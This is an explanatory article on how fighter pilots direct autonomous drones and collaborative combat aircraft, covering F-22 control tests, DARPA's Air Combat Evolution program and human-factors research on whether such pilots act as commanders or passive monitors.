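# Pilots and soldiers as mission managers of autonomous aircraft and drones

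## How one pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, people in a vehicle or on foot direct and work with uncrewed machines in military operations. Older texts call it "manned-unmanned teaming". In the air, a fighter pilot usually directs one or more jets that have no cockpit, and software on board each jet does the flying.

"Collaborative combat aircraft" (CCA) is the US Air Force's term for an uncrewed jet that flies itself and carries out tasks set by a human, usually the pilot of a nearby fighter. Officers and journalists also call these jets "loyal wingmen", after the pilot who flies beside a formation's leader in support. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists possible missions that include air-to-air combat, attacks on ground targets, electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving enemy radars and radios),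 targeting and reconnaissance. Cost explains much of the interest. The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft are so expensive to develop, buy and operate, and the service wants a CCA to cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. The exact price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, put it at roughly $30 million or less per aircraft in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

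People use the word "drone" for both a CCA and the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft that the US has long used for surveillance and air strikes. A Reaper pilot flies the aircraft from a ground station over a satellite link, while a sensor operator in the next seat works the cameras. Every Reaper in the air therefore occupies at least one crew, and a long flight takes several crews in shifts. A CCA doesn't need a person to fly it by hand, so one person might direct several, though how many is unsettled. The Belfer Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, places the Reaper and CCAs on one line of development and concludes that better machines have not removed the need for a "human in the loop", a person whose decision is part of how the system operates.

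### The F-22 flights

On October 21, 2025, the pilot of an F-22 Raptor, a single-seat stealth fighter, used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger drone in a test over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The Avenger is an older General Atomics jet that has served as a stand-in for CCAs for more than five years. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, led the test, General Atomics provided the drone, and L3Harris supplied the radios. The companies paid for the demonstration themselves, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit*. They disclosed very little about the commands. AviationPros' *Lockheed Martin Controls UAS Drone From Cockpit of Airborne F-22 Raptor* (2025) says the pilot had the drone execute "a specific mission profile", which could mean anything from a single route to a long sequence of tasks.

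More is public about a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California on February 13, 2026, again with an F-22 and an MQ-20. GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics company that builds the drone, listed four kinds of command that the pilot sent:

- execute tactical maneuvers
- adjust waypoints, the points that mark out a route
- fly a combat air patrol, which means guarding a piece of sky against enemy aircraft
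- engage an airborne threat

Autonodyne (2026), the Boston company whose software ran on the tablet, gave the same list but left out the engagement. The threat was simulated, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot for the first time directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of a CCA that the Air Force is buying. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force describing the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone's software interpreted these directives in real time and carried them out as maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force's description gives no more detail about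 the directives, so the February list is still the better guide to what a pilot tells a drone to do.

All three flights paired one pilot with one drone, so they are good evidence that the chain of control works but no evidence that a pilot can handle several aircraft at once, which the Air Force wants from the program. The details of the first two flights also come largely from companies that hope to sell the equipment. GA-ASI called the February mission "flawless", but neither its announcement nor Autonodyne's contains a figure for how long the pilot looked at the tablet or how often a command failed.

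### From the tablet to the flight path

On the February flight, the pilot ordered the patrol by picking the task on the tablet. Engineers call the tablet and its software the pilot vehicle interface, and the program on it that day was Autonodyne's Bashi. An older Autonodyne program, the subject of TWZ's *Here's How Fighter Pilots Could Control “Loyal Wingmen” Via A Tablet*, already displayed data from friendly drones and let the user send commands to one aircraft or to a networked group.

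The order then passes through an extra computer in the fighter. In the F-22 this is the GRACE module (Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment), which makes it easier to add new software to the jet, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. A datalink, a radio connection for digital messages between aircraft, then carries the order to the drone. For the October 2025 flight, the companies put one L3Harris radio in the F-22 and another in the MQ-20 Avenger. According to Airforce Technology, commands followed the same path in a test with the pilot in an F-35 on the ground. They went from a Bashi tablet through GRACE and the radio links to the autonomy software of an MQ-20 in the air, during a flight of three and a half hours.

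Two layers of software on the drone do the rest of the work. The upper layer, mission autonomy, works out how to do the task. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that develops tactics for CCAs, calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The lower layer, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft in the air and safe. For a patrol, the mission layer might compute an oval route over the area and a speed that saves fuel. The flight layer would then move the throttle and control surfaces to fly that route.

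The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a standard owned by the US government, defines how the two layers connect, so engineers can swap one mission program for another without rebuilding the aircraft. On a flight that Helfrich disclosed in February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew first under Shield AI's Hivemind and then, without landing, under Anduril's Lattice. Jensen noted that the competing programs are not equal, so a fighter pilot who has learned how one program handles a patrol order may have to learn how the next one does.

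In the last step, the drone sends messages back to the pilot over the datalink, which can include data on other aircraft. GA-ASI reported that in an exercise with an F-35, the MQ-20 passed along track data from ADS-B, the signal aircraft use to broadcast their own position. The pilot needs such messages to know how the task is going, but reading them adds to the work of flying a fighter.

### The US program in December 2026

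The American program moved from prototypes to production in June 2026, when the U.S. Air Force announced contracts for two designs, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril, four months ahead of schedule (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). In September it named them Vengeance and Fury (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). In the designations, F stands for fighter, Q for an unmanned aircraft, and a Y in front marks a prototype (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*), so the aircraft in the October test was a YFQ-44A and the production model is an FQ-44.

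The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) won the first production options. The Air Force will choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, after two six-month rounds of competition, so it isn't yet known whose software will carry out an F-22 pilot's orders in regular service. A company will receive its full license fee only if its software meets the operators' needs, judged partly on their feedback.

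F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control CCAs from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The Air Force expects the first CCAs to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 of them by 2032, more than it had recently planned (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). It also wants 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper. The eventual CCA fleet would number about 1,000, a figure that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, reached by assuming two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters. A YFQ-44A went through its first live-fire test in July 2026, and in August Air Force Materiel Command tested portable command posts for directing CCAs.

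Other countries are working on comparable aircraft. In Australia, Boeing's local branch makes the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force reported that one of its squadrons had taken the F-15EX fighter to Japan to test teaming with the Ghost Bat. The South Korean aircraft maker KAI showed a model of its KF-21 fighter with drone wingmen at the 2025 Dubai Airshow.

### Remote pilot, mission manager, commander, monitor

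News reports tend to write that the F-22 pilot "controlled" the drone. The word covers jobs that have little in common.

A remote pilot steers one aircraft. A Reaper pilot, for example, flies by satellite link but still banks the aircraft to keep a road in view, as a pilot on board would.

A mission manager sets tasks, limits and priorities for several autonomous machines but does not steer them. For example, an F-22 pilot might send one drone on patrol, move another's waypoints and decide which one takes priority if fuel runs short. The pilot in the February flight did this on a smaller scale, with only one drone and so no priorities to set between machines.

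Human subordinates can understand the purpose of an order and are accountable for what they do. When a flight leader tells a human wingman to guard the left side of the formation, the wingman may report low fuel, suggest a better position, or refuse if the order is unlawful. If the wingman shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators will question both the wingman and the leader. A CCA can transmit a fuel warning, but it cannot be held legally responsible for its actions.

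A passive monitor watches machines and accepts what they do or recommend without judging it independently. For example, a pilot might tap "approve" on every proposal that three drones send to a tablet, without looking at the radar.

That last pilot might have the same cockpit, tablet and drones as a mission manager, and tap the screen just as many times. The difference is whether the pilot weighed the proposal against anything else before approving it. The same person can go from managing to monitoring during one flight, perhaps without noticing.

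### Terms for dividing the work

A mission manager does what engineers call supervisory control, which means giving goals to an automatic system, watching it work and stepping in when needed. An airline pilot does this with an autopilot on every long flight, though the autopilot has little to decide. A CCA has more to decide, so the wording of its orders matters more.

Delegation means giving a machine a task and setting limits within which it may choose how to do it. According to Military Times (2026), the American flights are meant to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. How much authority a pilot keeps depends a good deal on the limits. If the order is just "Patrol this area", the software chooses the altitude, whether to use radar and how to respond to an intruder. It has much less to decide if the pilot adds "above 20,000 feet with your radar off, and come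 back when you are down to a third of your fuel".

Limits cannot cover everything, so the pilot and the machine also need a rule for approvals. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the human approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless the human stops it. If a patrolling drone detects an unknown aircraft and its software proposes to turn toward it, a drone managed by consent stays on its route until the pilot approves the turn, and one managed by exception turns unless the pilot objects in time. The two rules produce much the same result when the pilot is paying attention. When the pilot is busy, a drone that needs consent misses its chance to act, and one managed by exception goes ahead without anyone having considered whether it should.

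Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their current tasks take up. After the first F-22 flight, Lockheed Martin (2025) advertised "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, had difficulty with a tablet in an earlier trial. "It was really hard to fly the airplane, let alone the weapon system," he said in a 2024 podcast that TWZ quotes, and he also had a second aircraft to think about. John Clark, who then headed the Lockheed division behind the F-22 test, said the same year that a touch interface might be the fastest way to start experimenting but "may not be the end state". Workload directly affects span of control, the number of machines one person can direct before performance falls below an acceptable level. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per fighter.

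A pilot with little attention to spare has to accept some of what the machines report without checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should cast doubt on it. If a drone's software labels a contact as hostile, but the pilot's own display shows it following an airliner's route at an airliner's speed, a pilot who accepts the label shows automation bias. Operators usually guard against this with cross-checks, which are glances or queries to verify what the automation is doing. Each cross-check takes a moment of attention, and a pilot who checked everything would gain nothing from delegating. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine to the degree that it is reliable in the situation at hand. Software that identifies aircraft well over open sea, where there are few, may do badly in crowded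 airspace, in which case the pilot should rely on it less there.

Opinions differ on how this changes the pilot's role. One view is that delegation makes the pilot a commander, who leaves the flying of the other aircraft to software and concentrates on the battle. A more pessimistic view is that the pilot becomes a passive monitor, who approves what the software proposes, having neither the time nor the habit of questioning it. Some even expect the roles to reverse, with machines choosing the tasks and humans carrying them out. Others argue that the role depends on which tasks people delegate, within what limits and under what approval rules, and that the technology alone does not determine it.

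## The case that delegation makes pilots commanders: DARPA's Air Combat Evolution

In May 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, launched its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program to automate dogfights, the close-range fights in which pilots can see each other's aircraft. Its announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), is the clearest official statement of the view that delegation makes pilots commanders. In it, DARPA wrote that it wanted to speed up the transformation of pilots "from aircraft operators to mission battle commanders".

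DARPA started with dogfighting even though it expected dogfights to be rare in the future. Fights beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other by radar and fire missiles, have gradually become the main kind of air combat since the Vietnam War, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

The choice of dogfighting makes more sense as a way of building trust. New fighter pilots begin dogfighting as soon as they can take off, navigate and land. They may never need it in combat, but the exercise teaches them to handle the aircraft under pressure and helps others decide whether to trust them. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), pilots must master these maneuvers before harder missions such as escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defenses. DARPA wanted to put software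 through the same course, with instructor pilots watching. It also liked the dogfight as a test problem because the objective is clear, the outcome is measurable, and physics limits what either aircraft can do.

The argument is that software should do the split-second maneuvering in a dogfight because it reacts faster than a person and because the maneuvering leaves a pilot little attention for anything else. A pilot who has seen the software do this reliably could then stop watching it and think about the wider battle. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who first ran ACE, pictured pilots who "orchestrate large numbers of unmanned systems" while the AI handles the close fight.

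DARPA's plan for "mosaic warfare" also needed such pilots. Under this plan, a force relies less on a few expensive crewed aircraft and more on a mixture of crewed machines and cheap uncrewed ones. Commanders can recombine the machines for different jobs and replace the ones they lose. Putting a pilot in every machine would remove most of the cost advantage, so one person has to direct many of them and can't also be busy with a dogfight.

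Some of this had already happened in the F-35, according to its pilots. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* reports that military leaders describe the jet as a flying command center and its pilot as something like a team captain. Pilots said automated features make the F-35 easier to fly than older fighters, which leaves them freer to use the large amount of data it collects. No experiment measured this effect, but the pilots' accounts are a precedent for automation freeing pilots to do other important work.

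### What the human keeps

According to DARPA's program page, *ACE*, the human sets the overall strategy for an engagement, chooses and ranks targets, and selects the weapon, while the machine handles the details of maneuver and the tactics of the engagement.

Say four enemy fighters are approaching a tanker aircraft. Under this scheme, the pilot decides to defend the tanker, picks the two nearest fighters as the first targets and assigns missiles to them. Software works out the turns, speeds and angles.

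ACE would automate combat for the pilot's own jet as well as for the drones. DARPA wanted pilots to attend to the wider mission while "their aircraft and teamed unmanned systems" fought. In the F-22 flights of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, the pilot had to fly a fighter and direct a drone. Those flights adopted ACE's idea of the pilot as a manager, but not the automation that would free the pilot from flying the jet.

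The program had four technical areas, and DARPA hired separate teams for them, as DARPA (2020) announced:

- Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI wrote the dogfighting software, first for one aircraft against one, then for two against one and two against two.
- SoarTech worked on measuring pilots' trust and on new cockpit interfaces.
- Dynetics and Lockheed Martin studied how to scale the software up to large battles with many kinds of aircraft.
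- Calspan supplied full-size L-39 jet trainers for the last phase.

The plan was to start in simulation, move to small uncrewed aircraft, and then use full-size jets in 2023. Javorsek said the fights would become harder and more realistic only after pilots trusted the software in "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors".

Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office that ran ACE, described the program's ultimate purpose as "developing a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy". That is a narrower goal than turning pilots into commanders. A pilot could trust the software completely and still command poorly, or make little use of the time it saved.

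### AlphaDogfight

Before the main ACE program began, DARPA held a contest to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the event. Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin and a four-person firm. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organizers' account.

Each team wrote an "agent", a program that flew a simulated F-16. The most advanced agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so an agent could fight far more battles than any human pilot. APL trained its own opponents by self-play. Each new version fought a collection of its predecessors, and when it won often enough, a copy joined the collection. APL also made the task harder in steps as the agent improved.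 By the second event, in January 2020, four months after the contest began, the leading agents were producing something like the basic maneuvers that fighter pilots learn.

The finals took place on August 18–20, 2020. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the last match between AI agents. Its agent then won all five rounds against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's advanced weapons course. The pilot flew in a virtual reality headset.

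Heron's agent won most of the rounds very quickly. Its gun attacks from the front were accurate, and it often hit Banger around the "merge", the moment when two fighters meet and pass. In the fifth round, Banger survived the early passes by maneuvering sharply out of the plane of the fight. This prolonged the round, but Banger still lost.

The setup favored the agent. It received what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", so it knew exactly where both aircraft were and how they were moving. A real fighter has to work this out from imperfect sensors. APL tried to offset this advantage by giving Banger displays with matching information, although a person still has to read a display. Both sides had only guns. Nobody in the simulator could die in a head-on collision, a risk that would concern a pilot considering a frontal gun attack in a real F-16. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight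 Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek spoke of the AI beating a human "in this limited environment".

Even so, 5–0 is a striking result for software with less than a year of development. It is good evidence that a machine can learn to maneuver quickly and precisely enough to beat an expert under those rules.

These fights involved almost no command decisions, though. ACE leaves the choice of strategy, targets and weapons to the human, but here there was only one enemy and one gun, so nobody had to choose a target or a weapon. The only strategic aim was to win the duel. Banger's change of approach in the last round was perhaps the closest anyone came that day to making a commander's decision, and it delayed the loss but didn't prevent it.

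### Two against one

In February 2021, the ACE teams began simulating fights between a pair of friendly F-16s and one enemy. According to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team*, the agents now had a missile for longer shots as well as a gun. They also had to follow rules about clear lines of fire to avoid shooting their partner, which is especially important if one of the partners is going to be a person.

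Javorsek's main worry at this stage was the move from simulation to real flight. Earlier AI systems had proved "brittle" in that move because some relied on quirks of the simulator. For example, an agent might learn a turn that works only because the simulated aircraft responds to the controls instantly. It could win thousands of simulated fights with that turn and fail on its first real flight.

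The two-against-one fights tested teamwork between machines. AI flew both friendly F-16s, so neither had a pilot acting as the battle manager DARPA had in mind. *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, in Aerospace Testing International, reports that ACE began to study that role separately, in a jet trainer whose sensors recorded where test pilots looked as they divided their time between checking the automation and a battle-management task.

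### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

ACE skipped the small aircraft, and in December 2022 its developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the program from Javorsek, estimated that skipping the small aircraft saved a year or more. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew their own software against simulated enemies with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations.

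The next opponent was a real F-16 with a pilot in it. Over a couple of weeks in September 2023, the two jets maneuvered against each other above Edwards Air Force Base in California. They began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the jets would have covered those 2,000 feet in a little over a second. That helps explain why DARPA wanted machine reactions, and why a pilot in that position would have trouble planning a wider battle.

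Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the AI at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is the best evidence ACE produced, because a simulator can't show that software will behave safely a few thousand feet from a crewed aircraft. However, the weapons were simulated, and Johns Hopkins APL describes training rules and safety protocols in the software that connected the agents to the jet. The dogfights were therefore carefully prepared, and a real enemy would not follow training rules.

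The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The flights are therefore better understood as rapid development than as a long trial of one finished system.

Officials declined to give the AI's win-loss ratio in the dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing. That is fair, since the flights mainly tested whether machine learning could control a fighter safely. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, likewise told Kohler that people who saw only a dogfighting program were missing the point. But ACE's case for delegating the maneuvering also depends on the AI being good at it, and the only public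 score still comes from a simulator in 2020.

Air Combat Evolution promised to make pilots into commanders, but the safety pilots in its test aircraft were monitors, there to watch the software and intervene if something went wrong. Testing experimental software without them would have been reckless. Still, two weeks of successful monitoring can't show that a pilot in the same seat would have made a good battle manager.

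In April 2024, Hefron named a dogfight with a human pilot and an AI pilot on the same side as a future milestone. That would have come much closer to testing the commander view. The public demonstration in May instead put Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat of the X-62A while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Copp (2024) noted in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the technology was not fully developed.

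A year later, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the X-62A still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The AI could fly a dogfight, but only one in which people had arranged most of the surrounding battle.

### After ACE

The Air Force has since closed part of that gap. In April 2026, an AI agent in the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet trainer. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An intercept is easier than a fight, but the agent no longer depended on simulated sensor inputs to locate its target. Delegation also depends on rules that keep an agent inside limits set by its user, and engineers tested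 such rules too, as Kohler recounts in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The same aircraft has also been used to test Lockheed Martin software for evading missiles, according to Army Recognition.

ACE also produced a way to convert ordinary F-16s to fly under AI control. The VENOM program fits them with a kit that lets the pilot hand the controls to an AI agent, or take them back, with a switch. The kit requires no changes to the F-16's core software. DARPA (2026) announced that the first of these jets was flying under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida by July 2026, again with a pilot in the cockpit to monitor the agent. The converted F-16s bring ACE's original idea, a crewed fighter that can fight by itself while its pilot manages the battle, closer to ordinary squadron use than the one-of-a-kind X-62A did.

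The VENOM jets now serve ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which focuses on groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DARPA opened AIR to bidders in November 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI 'reinforcements' to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). Inside Defense reported that DARPA planned to test the software on crewed F-16s before transferring it to uncrewed aircraft. Shephard reported in *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* (August 2026) that tests with several aircraft should follow the single-aircraft flights within one to two years.

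By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, and the next step was combat at longer range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's Hivemind software had enabled several CCAs to fly in formation and carry out air combat tactics beyond visual range for the first time. Shield AI was one of the four developers whose agents flew the X-62A in 2022.

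James Valpiani, the Air Force general who ran AIR until July 2026, expects AI to help people manage the complexity of fighting at long range. He also said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of a real war and how far people can trust it there.

ACE's division of labor is also harder to apply at longer range. What counts as maneuver is fairly clear in a close dogfight but less clear at fifty miles. Suppose two drones approach an enemy fighter, and one turns on its radar to draw the enemy's attention while the other moves in silently for a shot. That could be an engagement tactic, which ACE leaves to software, but it is also a decision to risk one aircraft for a kill, which most people would call command. As the software gets better at long-range combat, it will be able to make more of these decisions unless somebody reserves them for the pilot.

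### Where the freed attention goes

The commander argument, as ACE makes it, has roughly five premises:

1. Software can handle maneuver and engagement tactics at least as well as a pilot.
2. Pilots will come to trust it enough to leave those tasks alone.
3. Leaving them alone frees a useful amount of attention.
4. The freed attention goes to command, meaning strategy, targets and weapons.
5. Pilots who give more attention to command will do it better.

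Most of ACE's published results concern the first of these premises. I don't think they settle it for real combat, because the win rate was withheld, but the premise looks much stronger than it did in 2019, when DARPA wrote that no AI could outduel a human in a fighter jet.

The contested premise is the fourth, that attention freed from flying goes to command. A pilot might instead watch the software, read the drones' messages, or relax a little. An air force might also use up the freed attention by giving the pilot more drones, as mosaic warfare encourages.

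Pilots of today's fighters face a more basic problem. They still fly their own jet, so the drone gives them another job without relieving them of any. Something like the VENOM kit could change this if an air force were willing to let AI fly a crewed fighter in combat.

Defenders of the commander view can reply that human flight leaders already direct wingmen without steering their aircraft, and that they stay engaged because their job is to run the fight and their superiors judge them on how they run it. Air forces could train and assess mission managers in the same way. This seems right, but it makes the outcome depend on training and on how the air force defines the job, while the 2019 announcement focused mostly on automation.

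ACE's own research also complicates the idea that command belongs to the human. One part of the program, AlphaMosaic, aimed to build an AI battle manager. Dynetics, which won a $2.6 million contract for its second phase, still described a single pilot commanding a large force. Yet the first phase had demonstrated AI that could "select air combat forces, plan strategy and execute tactics", according to ASDNews' *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (2022). Strategy was supposed to be the human's job. The description comes from a contractor's announcement, so it is weak evidence of how good the plans were, but it does show that DARPA was paying to automate some of the work it wanted to free the pilot to do.

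People who expect humans to keep a useful role often cite chess. Defense One describes research on "freestyle" games, in which players could consult computers. Even mediocre teams of a human and a machine beat the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The example supports the hope behind ACE, but a chess player has one board, complete information and time to think. The human's contribution also depended on spotting weaknesses in the computers of the day, which may disappear as the software improves.

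The 5–0 win over a pilot is evidence that a machine can take over the maneuvering. It bears on command only indirectly, by making it more plausible that a pilot could safely look away. DARPA picked dogfighting partly because anyone can tell who won. Command is much harder to score, because a pilot can lose after choosing the right target or win by luck after choosing badly.

Researchers could still test this directly by giving pilots the same simulated battle several times, with software flying their own jet in some runs and the pilots flying it in others. They could then compare which targets the pilots chose first, how many aircraft they lost and whether they protected what they had orders to protect. Neither AlphaDogfight nor the X-62A dogfights made that comparison.

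## The case that the manager becomes a passive monitor

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long doubted that automation simply frees people for higher duties. The classic statement of this doubt is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, but it also draws on some examples from cockpits.

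Designers often automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. They automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that this can make the job harder, because the easy parts are gone and the operator has had less practice when the difficult parts come up.

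On a patrol, a CCA's software might handle the route, the spacing and the fuel. The pilot would have to deal with a contact that the software can't identify, or a drone that stops responding. To do that well, the pilot needs to know what the drones have been doing for the past twenty minutes. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a pilot in a fight might have only seconds.

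Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive person can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The most the person can do is judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". This makes the 5–0 result in AlphaDogfight seem less reassuring, because a pilot who can't match the software's maneuvers can't easily tell a brilliant one from a mistake. That may not matter much for maneuvering, which ACE's designers wanted pilots to leave to the software, but it matters more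 if the software also identifies targets.

### Out of the loop

People who have been watching a machine do a job are often slow to take over when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, explains much of it by a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

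Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. A shift from active to passive processing of information most likely caused the loss of awareness, and the level of control people had over the automation made a large difference to how much they lost.

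A pilot who plans a drone's route around two enemy radars processes the information actively and knows why each turn is there, while a pilot who approves the same route on a tablet may process it passively and know only that it is a line with several bends. If one of the radars moves, the pilot who planned the route will probably see sooner which part has become dangerous.

Later experiments mostly supported Endsley's account. A 2014 review of 18 studies found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

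However, most of that evidence didn't come from experts doing their real jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, disputed that this was a fair test but agreed that the earlier review had lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. So it is still unclear how strongly the effect applies to fighter pilots, who are also experts.

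### From too many drones to passive approval

The argument against the commander view is that a pilot has limited attention, and each additional drone takes some of it. When that attention runs out, the drones follow their defaults, and a pilot who accepts those defaults is monitoring the drones rather than commanding them.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited. Michael Atwood found it hard enough to fly one jet while using a tablet to direct another.

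Each drone may also add demands, even if it flies itself well. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) observed that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more indications to monitor. Drones can also create work when their plans conflict. If two of them propose to attack the same aircraft, somebody has to notice and choose between them.

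But the argument holds only if the total demand exceeds what the pilot can handle, and two undemanding drones might never push it that high. The pessimist can reply that air forces have a reason to keep adding drones until the pilot is busy.

The claim that overloaded people fall back on defaults is uncertain, because a 1972 study by H. W. Sinaiko, quoted by Bainbridge, found nearly the opposite. People let a computer make most of the assignments when loads were light, but they "much more often stepped in" and overrode it when loads were heavy. Another study in Bainbridge's review found that people made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

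These findings weaken the psychological claim, but a default can take effect without anyone choosing to rely on it. For example, a drone managed by exception goes ahead if the pilot is too busy to object. An overloaded pilot also cannot take over flying four jets the way an operator might take over a list of assignments. Under management by consent, the pilot would be tempted to approve every request just to clear the queue, which would be most serious if one of the requests was to fire a weapon.

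Whether accepting a default counts as passive monitoring depends on what the pilot considered beforehand. A pilot who decided before takeoff that drones may turn toward unknown aircraft, but may not cross a certain border, has already used some judgment and doesn't need to repeat it each time a drone turns.

### Boredom and overload in the same mission

Pilots can also become passive because they have too little to do. Hawley and colleagues noted that designers look first for overload but that underload "can be even more troublesome". In an email about Army air defense crews, Major General Michael Vane described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

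A pilot can have too little to do and then too much on the same flight. Suppose a pilot and three drones patrol for two hours and see nothing. Then six aircraft appear, one drone loses its datalink, and the other two each propose a different response. The pilot had little reason to keep a detailed picture of the situation during the quiet period, and so has to make the most decisions when least informed. Giving more work to the software might help with the rush but would leave the pilot even less to do during the quiet period.

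Today's fighter pilots have more protection against boredom than managers in a ground station because they still fly their own jet. ACE's plan for software to fly the pilot's jet as well would free attention during the fight but remove some of that protection.

Some evidence suggests that people use freed attention well. Bainbridge described a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft had an emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things. This slightly supports the commander view, though it relies on pilots' own reports of their planning.

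### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

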